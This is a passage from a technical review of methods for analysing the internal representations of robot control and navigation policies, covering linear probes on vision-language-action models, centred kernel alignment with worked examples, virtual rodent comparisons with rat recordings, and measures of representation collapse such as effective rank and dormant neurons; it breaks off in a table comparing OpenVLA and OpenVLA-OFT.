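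Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory at the end of a run, limited to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true plans divided by the total area the two cover. Trained agents averaged 32.5%. As a baseline, the researchers moved an untrained agent along the same paths and decoded its memory, which scored 12.5%. Because the paths were the same, the difference came from what the trained agents had learned to store. The predictions also relied on what the decoder had learned about houses in general, such as that they have corridors, and the researchers acknowledge that the memory alone could not reveal unvisited places.

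In a further test, a second agent started at the same point as the first, but with the first agent's final memory. The first agent scored 62.9% on efficiency, which compares an agent's path with the shortest one. The second agent scored 85.0% and took shortcuts. Memories from an untrained agent helped no more than empty ones. The first agent's memory therefore contained information that another agent could learn to use, which a probe alone cannot establish.

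The researchers found no conclusive evidence of decodable maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that the earlier agents built maps only because they had no easier way to solve the task. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes efficient spatial mapping as a continuing challenge for navigation policies trained end to end and proposes a recurrent memory designed for it.

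### Robot state and actions in four VLAs

Buurmeijer and colleagues made the broadest comparison of linear probes on VLAs, and they call their probes observers. They tested π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on LIBERO and DROID, and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2. DROID and BridgeData V2 both come from real robots. Each probe predicted one number from the backbone's averaged activations. The state labels were the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The action labels were the corresponding commands, averaged over the chunk for models that predict several actions together.

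Across the models and datasets, R² ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for position and from 0.53 to 0.99 for orientation. The probes classified the gripper as open or closed almost perfectly. Scores for the action commands were well below those for the corresponding states, and they fell by roughly a third from LIBERO to DROID, while the state scores hardly changed.

The paper reports no baseline from raw inputs or an untrained network for these scores. If a model can receive the gripper's position as text, as π0.5 can, an analyst should expect a score near 1.00 even if the policy doesn't use it. The OpenVLA scores are more informative because that model received one image and no measurements of the robot's body, so the probe had to rely on what the network extracted from the image. The lowest orientation scores may be partly due to the labels, because the probes predicted roll, pitch and yaw directly,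 and these angles can jump from 180° to −180° when the gripper barely moves.

Buurmeijer and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in action scores on real robots. The first is that LIBERO's demonstrations are scripted, so a policy may learn a fairly rigid mapping from state to action, while people controlling real robots act in more varied ways. The second is that real action labels are noisier, which limits any probe's score. Given the first explanation, a useful baseline is to predict the recorded action directly from the recorded state. If that works nearly as well as the action probe on LIBERO, the probe may only be decoding the state. The choice of layers may also matter, because π0 and π0.5 generate their actions in the action expert, which the researchers did not probe.

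In their abstract on the ICML conference site, Buurmeijer and colleagues say that a linear probe separates OpenVLA's action features poorly but recovers those of π0.5 accurately. In the full paper, they report linear information in both kinds of model and a larger gap between simulated and real data than between architectures. The full paper's more cautious claim is easier to defend because OpenVLA and π0.5 were tested on different datasets.

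A probe may also predict the state accurately on ordinary episodes but respond weakly when only the state changes, as the title of *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) describes. Confounds in the recordings could cause this. An analyst can check by moving the can in known steps and measuring how far the probe's estimate moves. If the can moves 5 centimetres and the estimate moves 1 centimetre, a high R² on ordinary episodes is misleading.

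### Relations between objects and their physical properties

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) decoded statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" and "the gripper has grasped the bowl" from OpenVLA. They started with 224 statements about objects and 12 about actions. They collected five successful episodes for each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks and kept each episode whole when splitting the data. They fitted one probe for objects and one for actions at each of 33 layers, counting the input embedding as layer 0.

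Accuracy exceeded 90% at most layers and was much lower at layer 0. Lu and colleagues had expected accuracy to be higher for objects in early layers and for actions in later ones, but they didn't find this pattern. They suspect the task was too easy to reveal it. Apart from two black bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always put one of those bowls on the plate.

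A filter removed statements that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of training frames. A statement that is true in 95% of frames passes this filter, and always guessing "true" would be right 95% of the time. An accuracy above 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each statement was true. Balanced accuracy would have made the scores easier to compare.

Xu used balanced accuracy and tested the probes on objects that were not in their training data, which is a harder test. The study covered seven VLAs and twelve properties, and the probes predicted every property better than chance on average. Probes that used the tokens naming the object scored 0.19 above chance for mass, 0.30 for price and 0.41 for category.

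The scores for mass and category are not directly comparable. The mass test is a choice between two objects, so chance is 0.5 and the largest possible gain over chance is 0.5. Category has several possible answers, so chance is lower and the possible gain is larger. Price uses the same pairwise test as mass, and accuracy was 0.80 for price and 0.69 for mass, so mass still appears harder to read. Some of that difference may come from the labels, which GPT-4.1 supplied from the objects' names. Its answers agreed with measured masses in about 84% of comparisons, and Xu had no human reference for price.

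### Predicting how the scene will change

The studies above mostly decode information about the present. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether the policy's activations also predict what will happen next, which they treat as evidence of an internal world model. They averaged the image embeddings at each time step and trained probes to predict the change in this average after K steps. Predicting the future embedding itself would have been too easy, because it is almost the same as the current one.

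Molinari and colleagues used 400 LIBERO episodes and fitted probes at four layers. The linear probes used lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and tends to set many of them to zero. The best R² on test data was between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step ahead, depending on the LIBERO suite, and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps ahead. Middle layers generally did best. MLP probes never significantly outperformed linear ones in 48 comparisons, though the researchers note that 400 episodes may be too few to train an MLP well.

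They also fitted probes to the current image embeddings alone, and in every case these did worse than the best probe with access to activations. This is a better baseline than chance, but the embedding probes were at a disadvantage because they received only the average over all image patches. OpenVLA processed each patch separately and could retain details that averaging removed. Also, 12 of the 16 best probes received both the activations and the embeddings, so their success shows only that the activations added something to the averaged image, not that the activations alone predict better.

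The statistical tests probably also overstate the certainty. Molinari and colleagues shuffled the labels 100 times, which doesn't control for slow drift. They computed confidence intervals by resampling blocks of consecutive steps, with the block length set to the cube root of the number of rows. With about 2,500 test steps per suite, each block would have 13 steps. The labels for K = 30 overlap for 30 steps, so neighbouring blocks share much of their information and the intervals will tend to be too narrow.

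Even if a probe reliably predicts the future scene, the policy may represent only the movement it is about to make, rather than how the world responds to actions. The movement alone could be enough to predict the scene in recorded episodes. A world model should also predict what would happen if the robot did something else. To test this, researchers would have to make the robot take different actions from the same starting state and see whether a probe that is also given the chosen action can predict each outcome.

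## Comparing two representations with centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures the overall similarity between two sets of activations as a single number. Analysts can use it to compare how two policies trained from different random seeds represent the same camera images, or to compare a simulated rat's network with a real rat's brain. A probe, by contrast, tests for one quantity that the analyst has to choose in advance. CKA takes a few lines of code, but the result is easy to misread.

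### Why units can't be matched one to one

Unit 12 might be active when the gripper is closed in one policy but not in another. Swapping units 12 and 40 in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's actions, so training from a different seed can produce any ordering of the units. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) calls this lack of correspondence a key challenge in its discussion of similarity measures, and uses CKA to get around it.

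Even in the right order, the units of two networks may not match, because one network may spread across several units what the other keeps in one. Let p be an object's position (−1 for left, 1 for right) and g the gripper's state (−1 for open, 1 for closed), with all four combinations equally common. One network has a unit for p and a unit for g. Another has units for (p + g)/√2 and (g − p)/√2. Each unit in the first network has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with both units in the second, so no one-to-one pairing matches them. But both networks place the four combinations at the corners of a square, and the two squares differ only by a 45° rotation, so CKA gives the networks a score of 1.

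### Building the score

Both networks have to process the same n inputs, for example the saved observations from one policy's rollouts. The matrix X has a row for each input and a column for each unit of the first network. Y has the same inputs in the same order, but it can have a different number of columns. The analyst subtracts each column's mean and calculates linear CKA, which *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives as

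CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY is proportional to the covariance between a unit in X and a unit in Y, so the numerator adds up squared covariances over every pair, and there is no need to match units between the networks first. The denominator makes the score 1 when a network is compared with itself.

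The same number also comes from comparing inputs with each other. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first network's activations for inputs i and j, and it is large when the network responds to them similarly. Since

‖XᵀY‖² = tr(XᵀYYᵀX) = tr(KL) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

CKA is the cosine of the angle between K and L (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025). It is close to 1 if pairs of inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

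Other measures of similarity between inputs can replace the dot product. *MIPIC* (2026) gives the general version, in which the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) replaces the sum of products:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

Multiplying a matrix on both sides by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, subtracts its row and column means. CKA is HSIC(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L). When K and L contain dot products, this equals the formula with centred columns. Which form needs less computation depends on the data. With 200 inputs and 4,096 units, K and L are only 200 by 200. With 15,000 time steps from a 128-unit LSTM, XᵀX is only 128 by 128, much smaller than K.

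Some papers print the formula incorrectly. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* squares both norms in the denominator, and Merel and colleagues leave out the square in the numerator. Their code may well be right, but both printed formulas give a score that changes with the scale of the activations. A quick way to check an implementation is to compare a matrix with itself, which should give a score of 1.

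Rotating a network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same constant, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does not.

### A worked example with a position and a gripper

This example reuses the four states, with p = (−1, −1, 1, 1) and g = (−1, 1, −1, 1). Network X's representation has columns p and g, network Y's has 3p and g, and network Z's has only 3p. Each column already has a mean of zero.

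For X and Y, the cross-product XᵀY has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared norm is 144 + 16 = 160. The matrix XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and a norm of √32, or 5.66. YᵀY has 36 and 4, with a norm of √1,312, or 36.2. Therefore

CKA(X, Y) = 160/(5.66 × 36.2) = 0.78

For Y and Z, the cross-product has entries 36 and 0, and ZᵀZ is just 36:

CKA(Y, Z) = 1,296/(36.2 × 36) = 0.99

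A linear probe would read position and gripper perfectly from either X or Y for all four states, while Z contains no information about the gripper. Yet CKA is much higher between Y and Z than between Y and X.

The dot products show why. The first two states differ only in the gripper. Their dot product is 0 in X, 8 in Y and 9 in Z, so the two states are nearly the same in both Y and Z. In Y, position has three times the spread of the gripper and so nine times its variance. Because CKA squares covariances, position contributes 81 times as much to ‖YᵀY‖² (1,296 against 16). High-variance directions therefore dominate the score. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) points out that this applies to both networks, since linear CKA depends on the singular values of each.

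CKA can miss changes in low-variance signals, which is a serious weakness for robot policies. The arm's position varies widely during a rollout and probably accounts for much of the variance in many layers. The signal for opening the gripper may be small, but a later layer can still give it a large weight. Fine-tuning could destroy that signal, leaving the robot unable to release an object, while CKA between the original and fine-tuned layers stays at 0.99.

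### Canonical correlation and representational similarity analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is unaffected by stretching. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly. It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this until the smaller network has no dimensions left.

| Pair | CKA | Canonical correlations | CKA with every unit rescaled to variance 1 | Networks that encode the gripper |
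|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.78 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | Both |
| Y and Z | 0.99 | 1 | 0.71 | Only Y |
| X and Z | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | Only X |

CCA correctly shows that X and Y contain the same information. Z has only one dimension, so CCA returns a single correlation for Y and Z, which is 1. Averaging over the smaller network's dimensions would therefore give 1, even though Z lacks the gripper information. Dividing by Y's two dimensions would give 0.5.

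CCA's main problem is that it gives a direction of pure noise as much weight as a direction that carries most of the signal. It also fails altogether when layers are wide relative to the number of inputs. If both layers have 4,096 units and there are only 200 inputs, the units can fit any pattern across those inputs, so every canonical correlation will normally be 1. *MIPIC* gives a different reason for preferring CKA, that CCA is sensitive to simple transformations of the features. This seems to conflict with the fact that exact CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. A common compromise, SVCCA, keeps only the largest principal components of each layer before applying CCA, but this can discard a small gripper signal.

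Rescaling each unit fixes the example because position and gripper are encoded in separate units. If Y were rotated by 45°, both units would have the same variance and rescaling would change nothing. Rescaling along the principal components would still work, but it amplifies noise, as CCA does.

Neuroscientists use a related method, representational similarity analysis (RSA). They record responses to a set of stimuli, build a matrix of the similarities between responses to each pair of stimuli, and compare that matrix with one from another brain area or a network. RSA suits comparisons between a rat and a computer model because it doesn't require neurons and units to share a scale. Linear CKA is one form of RSA, with centred dot products as the similarity and a cosine as the comparison. Other forms use distances or rank correlations. An analyst can also build the second matrix from measurements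 such as joint angles, to test whether moments of behaviour with similar measurements also have similar activations in a layer.

### Few inputs, outliers and shared inputs

With few inputs, even unrelated networks get high CKA scores. If the activations of two networks are independent Gaussian noise, the expected score is approximately

d/(n + d)

where d is the effective number of dimensions in each layer. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. A layer with 4,096 equally variable units has d = 4,096, and a layer dominated by one direction has d close to 1. For d = 100, unrelated networks score about 0.67 with 50 inputs, 0.09 with 1,000 and 0.007 with 15,000.

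Correlated time steps raise this floor. If both networks' activations have a step-to-step correlation of 0.95, 15,000 steps give the same floor as about 770 independent inputs. For d = 100, that raises the floor from 0.007 to 0.11.

The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L. Every input resembles itself, so these entries are large and positive in both matrices even if the networks have nothing in common. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* lists an unbiased version among the refinements of CKA. It sets the diagonals to zero, which gives K̃ and L̃, and replaces HSIC with

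[tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

With this correction, unrelated networks score close to zero on average, and sometimes slightly below it. In robot data, the correction still leaves pairs of neighbouring time steps in the matrices, and these steps are almost as similar to each other as each is to itself. Sampling one time step from each of many episodes avoids this problem.

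A single unusual frame can also distort the score. Suppose two unrelated networks with d = 100 process 1,000 inputs and score 0.09. If one frame produces activation vectors with ten times the usual norm in both networks, CKA rises to about 0.5, because that frame's diagonal entry is 100 times the usual size in each matrix. Zeroing the diagonal removes most of this effect, but it doesn't help much if a camera fault lasts for several frames, because the faulty frames also resemble one another. The analyst can check for such distortion by recomputing the score without the rows that have the largest norms.

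Two policies can score highly because both preserve similarities between their input images, whatever they learned. For example, when two frames both show the gripper above the can, they share most of their pixels, and even a network with random weights is likely to give them similar activations. One remedy is to calculate a similarity matrix for the inputs, use regression to remove the part of K and L that it predicts, and compare what is left. This may remove too much, since a policy can also learn to rely on a similarity that was already present in the images.

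Nearest-neighbour versions compare only local structure. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes one called CKNNA, which restricts the calculation to pairs of inputs that are among each other's closest neighbours in both networks. This reduces the influence of large-scale differences, such as those between tasks. But it doesn't solve the problem in the worked example. With one neighbour per state, the states form the same pairs in Y and Z, so the score is exactly 1.

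### What to report with a CKA score

A CKA score has no fixed meaning, so an analyst needs baseline scores to compare it with. Suppose two trained policies score 0.92 at layer 12. If two untrained copies score 0.90 on the same images, training explains little of the resemblance. If the untrained copies score 0.40, the policies have probably learned something in common. A CKA score between each layer and the raw input shows how closely the layer preserves the pattern of similarities among the inputs.

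To estimate the floor, the analyst can mismatch the episodes of the two networks, as in the null test for probes. For the ceiling, the analyst can compare two copies of the same policy trained from different seeds, which shows how much variation to expect without any change in design. This comparison also tests the measure itself, because a measure that matched layer 3 in one copy with layer 15 in the other would be hard to trust. *System identification of neural systems* reports that earlier work showed CKA finds a strong correspondence between layers of models trained from different initialisations.

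The analyst can detect the kind of loss in the worked example by removing the largest principal components and repeating the comparison. Training probes to predict quantities the task depends on is even better. A probe for the gripper would score an R² of 1 on Y and 0 on Z, even though the CKA is 0.99.

Architecture is another confound. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* trained recurrent networks on three small tasks, including one that required remembering the last signal on each input. Both CKA and SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture. A low score between an LSTM and a transformer may therefore reflect their different architectures, even if they solve the task in the same way. Comparing checkpoints of one policy avoids this confound.

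### A virtual rodent with four tasks

Merel and colleagues used CKA to find out what the different layers of a motor controller do. Their simulated rat, modelled on measurements of laboratory animals, had 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a 64 × 64 pixel camera on its head and sensors for its joints, paws and balance. One network learned four tasks:

- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps at a target speed
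- searching a maze for blue orbs
- climbing out of a hilly bowl
- touching an orb with a forepaw and touching it again 800 milliseconds later, within 100 milliseconds either way

The network received no signal telling it which task it was in, so it had to work this out from the camera image.

The agent's inputs first enter a recurrent module called the core, which the researchers trained to predict future reward. The core passes its output to a policy module, which has one, two or three LSTM layers and produces the movements. During training, errors from the policy module do not change the core. The core is therefore likely to represent things that predict reward, such as the task, while the policy layers are likely to represent movement.

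Behaviour has no separate stimuli like the pictures in a vision experiment, so the researchers used their 50 clusters of behaviour instead. They described the rat's behaviour with eight sets of features, including joint angles, actuator forces, posture, and movement at slow (0.3 to 5 Hz) and fast (5 to 25 Hz) frequencies, and clustered the time points separately for each set. They then averaged the layer's activity and the behavioural features within each cluster, and used CKA to compare the two resulting 50-row matrices.

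Policy layers resembled fast movement more closely than the core did. The core moderately resembled movement overall, and resembled slow features more strongly. In networks with three policy layers, the layer nearest the core encoded slow movement more strongly, and the layer nearest the output fast movement. The pattern was largely the same across the architectures tested.

No policy layer strongly resembled the actuator forces, and Merel and colleagues conclude that the networks primarily represent behaviour. The worked example suggests some caution about this conclusion. The network calculates its motor commands from the last policy layer, so that layer must carry information about them. A low CKA means that this information doesn't dominate the layer's variance, but it doesn't show how well a probe could decode the forces.

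With only fifty clusters, two unrelated layers of 128 neurons would score about 0.72 if all 128 directions varied equally, and about 0.17 if each layer had ten effective dimensions. These figures are only a rough guide, because cluster averages aren't random noise, but Merel and colleagues do not report what unrelated layers would score. A policy layer with more effective dimensions than the core would score higher even if neither encoded the behaviour. Each feature set also had its own clusters, so differences between the scores for fast and slow movement may partly come from the clustering.

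To compare two tasks, the researchers kept only the clusters that occurred in both and calculated CKA for the same layer across the two. The final policy layer's arrangement in the maze was similar to its arrangements in the two-touch and gap-jumping tasks. The core's arrangements differed more. Networks with one policy layer shared more between tasks than those with three, which the researchers attribute to the smaller capacity of the networks with one.

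Interventions gave stronger evidence for the division of labour. In the two-touch task, Merel and colleagues held selected neurons fixed at their average activity. Holding 64 neurons fixed in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump that one of the rats used to reach the orb. Holding neurons fixed in the core left the jump intact, though the rat sometimes missed the orb. They also overwrote a layer's activity with an average recording from a spin. This sometimes made the rat spin, but it worked more reliably in layers close to the output and rarely worked in the core. The results from holding neurons fixed come from only two trained networks, and the success of overwriting depended on the rat's posture at the time.

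### Comparing a virtual rodent with recordings from rats

The first virtual rodent learned its movements from reward alone, so no real rat was doing the same thing at the same time. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained networks to copy real rats in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*. Six cameras filmed rats moving freely in an arena while electrodes recorded neurons in the motor cortex or the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. Software tracked 23 points on each animal's body. After training on 847 five-second clips, the networks could imitate movements that weren't in the training data, so the researchers could run them on all 607 hours of recordings.

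Each network receives the simulated body's current state and the rat's movements over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds, and returns the joint torques needed to follow those movements. Control engineers call this function an inverse dynamics model because it works backwards from a desired motion to the forces that would produce it.

Aldarondo and colleagues first predicted the activity of individual neurons in 20-millisecond bins of held-out data. The network's activations predicted this activity better than any measured movement feature in both regions. The best predictions came from the first layer of the network's decoder, which turns the compressed movement plan and the body's state into torques. Posture was the best predictor among the movement features.

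They then used RSA to compare whole populations. They averaged the activity for each behaviour, such as walking or grooming, and measured the distance between every pair, using a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance where CKA uses dot products. A Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its variability, so a few noisy directions can't dominate the result. Cross-validation estimates the distance from separate parts of the data, so noise doesn't make two identical behaviours look different. The distance matrices from both brain regions were more similar to the network's than to those of any movement feature. Networks that imitated the rats more accurately and for longer also matched the brain better.

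The network might predict neurons better than the movement features do simply because it contains more information. It combines the planned movement with the current state of the body, while each feature describes only one aspect of behaviour. The researchers' experiments with altered bodies help to answer this objection. They trained networks to control rats with between half and twice the normal mass, or with heads that were too light or too heavy. These networks still combined a planned movement with a body state, but many predicted the neurons less well. Some of the advantage therefore seems to depend on having learned the dynamics of a realistic body. However, many of these networks also imitated the rats less accurately, so it is difficult to separate the effect of learning unrealistic dynamics from the effect of poorer imitation.

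In *Author Correction*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) report that a bug had periodically dropped spikes from some cells in the neural data, and the quality filters then excluded those cells. The corrected recordings contain 2,654 neurons from the striatum and 1,177 from the motor cortex, up from 1,249 and 843. The researchers report that the results are unchanged, with effects of comparable size.

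Other groups have since built whole-body models of mice. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes one with muscles in its upper limbs. Its developers used it to study recordings from motor and sensory cortex while mice adapted their movements, and to investigate which coordinate system the neurons use for errors between expected and actual sensations.

### Comparing agents, tasks and mazes

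A low CKA score can help an analyst decide which layers to examine. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, compared two agents whose objectives differed by a single term. One maximised reward and solved the task, and the other failed. Their layers were very similar under CKA, except for the last layer of the network that evaluates actions and the layers that represent uncertainty. When the researchers inspected the outputs of the uncertainty layers, they found that the failing agent was confident only about what would happen if it moved down. It had apparently chosen that action repeatedly and collected too little data about the others.

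In meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, researchers sometimes want representations to differ between tasks. In *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) added neurons that can weaken, cancel or reverse the input to other neurons depending on the task. They treat greater dissimilarity across tasks as a sign of richer representations, and report that their network had richer representations and performed better on complex tasks. On a simple navigation task, the standard network performed about as well as theirs. Comparisons like this should use the same observations for each task, because if the agent visits different places in different tasks, a low CKA may only reflect differences in what it observed.

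The second matrix can also describe something outside any network. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in unfamiliar mazes. They gave it a record of another agent's exploration and a current location, and it had to choose the next move. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so anything it learned about a new maze had to be in its activations.

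Some mazes were 5 × 5 grids and others were branching trees. Fang and Rajan recorded the transformer's activation for each location and used kernel alignment, a measure from the same family as CKA, to compare the similarities between these activations with the maze's true layout. In the grids, alignment rose as the transformer received a longer record of exploration, and it was highest in the second layer. Alignment also rose in the tree mazes but stayed lower than in the grids. Plots of the tree-maze activations showed the coarse branching structure more clearly than exact locations.

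The researchers included a baseline from the raw inputs because those inputs already contained some information about the layout. Each location appeared to the transformer as a random list of ten numbers, and nearby locations had correlated lists. In addition to the alignment score, the researchers used a linear probe, which recovered a location's coordinates in new grids with an error of less than one square by the second layer.

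The transformer also took shortcuts in more than 60% of test runs on the grids, compared with 2% for random behaviour. Fang and Rajan then blocked its second layer from reading parts of the exploration record. Its choices got worse when they blocked the entries near the current location or the goal, but not when they blocked the entries along the path between them. This is evidence against step-by-step route planning. They propose that the transformer works out the direction from its location to the goal and moves that way, which would require the kind of map that the alignment scores detected.

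## Tracking how training changes a policy's representations

An analyst who saves checkpoints during training can compare a network with its earlier versions. They might do this to find out whether a policy is losing its capacity to learn during reinforcement learning, or what happens to a VLA's original backbone during fine-tuning.

### Effective rank

In reinforcement learning, a network's training data and targets keep changing. As the policy improves, it reaches new states. Many algorithms also train a value network to predict future reward, partly using its own predictions as targets. After many such changes, a layer's activations may vary along only a few directions, making it harder for the network to learn from further training.

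Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They take a matrix with one row of activations per input and calculate its singular values, which give the size of the activations along a set of perpendicular directions. With the singular values σ sorted from largest to smallest, the effective rank is the smallest k for which

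(σ₁ + … + σₖ)/(σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

Here d is the number of singular values, and δ is usually 0.01, so the k directions must account for 99% of the sum.

Suppose a layer has singular values of 10, 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 16.2. The first three make up 98.8% of the sum and the first four make up 99.4%, so the effective rank is 4 if the threshold is 99% of the sum. With a 95% threshold, it would be 3.

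The fourth direction in this example adds little to the layer's variance, which depends on squared singular values. If the columns are centred, the first two directions hold 99.2% of the variance. A layer of 512 units could have one singular value of 100 and 511 of 0.1. Its effective rank would be 497, even though 99.95% of its variance lies along a single direction. The directions counted in a high effective rank can therefore be mostly noise, so it helps to plot the singular values too.

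The rank also depends on the inputs. A robot that has learned to walk steadily produces less varied observations than one that keeps falling over, so the rank can drop without any loss of capacity. As with CKA, every checkpoint should process the same saved observations. The number of observations should be much larger than the number of units in the layer, because the rank can't exceed the number of observations.

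### Dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues looked at individual units in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They divide each unit's average absolute activation by the average for its layer:

sᵢ = mean|hᵢ| / [(1/H) Σⱼ mean|hⱼ|]

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i, H is the number of units, and the means are over inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a small threshold, and the dormant-neuron ratio is the share of units that are dormant. If four units have average absolute activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.49 and 0.01, the layer average is 1.0, so each unit's score equals its average absolute activation. With a threshold of 0.025, one unit is dormant and the ratio is 25%.

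Sokar and colleagues found that the proportion of dormant units rose as value networks learned Atari games, and that dormant units tended to stay dormant. Their remedy periodically gives those units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. This improved performance, especially when the network was updated many times per step of experience.

The two measures can give conflicting results. If every unit in a layer is active and they all carry the same signal, no unit is dormant but the effective rank is 1.

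The dormancy score can be misleading for robot controllers. Suppose a unit is active only when someone shoves the robot, which happens in 1% of frames. If its activation is 2 in those frames, it averages 0.02 overall. In a layer that averages 1.0, it counts as dormant, although the robot may need it to stay upright. The score can also miss a problem with tanh units, which many small control networks use and whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. A tanh unit stuck near 1 passes back almost no training signal but doesn't count as dormant.

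### Does low rank cause poor performance?

Kumar and colleagues thought that a loss of effective rank hurt performance. Effective rank fell as their value networks trained, and lower rank was associated with worse performance. Penalizing the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values often improved results.

Gulcehre and colleagues challenged this in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022). They found a direct association between rank and performance only under restricted conditions, and it disappeared when they varied training settings such as the learning rate more widely. A training setting can change both rank and performance without one causing the other. Lyle and colleagues reported in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023) that networks often lose the ability to learn even without saturated units, so a network with a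 low dormant ratio may still have lost that ability.

Most of this early evidence came from value networks. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla et al., 2024) examined proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training robot controllers that limits how far each update moves the policy. On Atari and simulated robot tasks, the rank of PPO's features fell and the networks lost capacity. Making the training data less stationary worsened the problem until the policy collapsed, whether or not the value network still performed well. Adding a loss that limited changes to the features reduced the collapse.

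Dohare and colleagues saw a similar decline in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) when they used standard PPO to train a simulated ant to keep walking as the friction changed. Resetting little-used units while keeping weights small helped. For continuous control from camera images, *DrM* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) links a high dormant ratio early in training to robots that barely move. In that setting, the ratio indicates poor exploration at the start rather than a decline after long training.

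The successful remedies are the best evidence that rank plays a causal role, but each changes more than the rank. A penalty on singular values also affects the size of the weights, and resetting units adds randomness. A low rank is also not necessarily harmful. In Rush and colleagues' walking controller, for example, at most twelve directions of the hidden state can affect the twelve torques at a given step.

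A network's ability to keep learning can be tested directly. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of a network's checkpoints to fit new random targets. If a late checkpoint fits them worse than an early one, the network has lost capacity, whatever the rank of its representation.

### Language and image pretraining before robots

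Pretrained networks raise a different problem because they start with representations worth keeping. Takagi (2022) studied this in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, before most current VLAs existed. The paper covers offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. Takagi compared a transformer pretrained on text, one pretrained on images and one with random weights.

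On a simulated hopping robot, the text-pretrained network scored 79.5, the randomly initialized one 67.7 and the image-pretrained one 2.6. CKA between each network's activations before and after fine-tuning was low in nearly all layers for both pretrained networks, and generally higher for the randomly initialized one. Fine-tuning therefore changed the representations of both the best and the worst performing networks substantially.

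The pretrained networks' weights had changed very little. Takagi suggests that a change in the early layers can spread through the skip connections, which carry activations forward, and alter later representations even if the later weights don't change. The image-pretrained network may have failed because its gradients, the signals that update the weights, were so large that the training procedure kept cutting them to a fixed maximum size.

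### What fine-tuning changes in a VLA backbone

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren et al., 2026) tracks π0.5 and OpenVLA across three checkpoints: the original vision-language model, the VLA after robot pretraining, and the VLA after fine-tuning on LIBERO. For each input, it averages the activations over image tokens, over text tokens, and over both together. It then calculates CKA between the same layer in two checkpoints and averages the scores over layers. A low average means the representation changed a lot.

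In π0.5, text representations drifted most. In OpenVLA, the text averages stayed closer to the original, while the image and joint averages changed more. Shi and colleagues interpret the π0.5 result as language turning into "task-conditioned control features". CKA shows that the arrangement of inputs changed but not what the new arrangement encodes, so it is not enough to support this interpretation. In separate tests by Shi and colleagues of which inputs the policies use, π0.5 depended less than OpenVLA on reading the text tokens while generating actions, so the representation that changes most is not necessarily the one that most affects the robot's actions.

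The method has other limits. The researchers didn't calculate CKA for random features or shuffled inputs, so they make claims only about relative drift. Averaging over layers can also hide a local change. If 17 of 18 layers score 0.99 and one scores 0.10, the mean is still 0.94. The text scores are based on few distinct inputs, since the four LIBERO suites contain only 40 instructions. The text inputs also used a neutral prompt, "A photo of a robot" followed by the instruction, rather than the prompt the policies receive when they act.

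Grant and colleagues compared OpenVLA with its continuous-action variant, OpenVLA-OFT, layer by layer. They fed both models the same 50 images per LIBERO suite, averaged each layer's activations over the images, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages.

| Layers | OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 |
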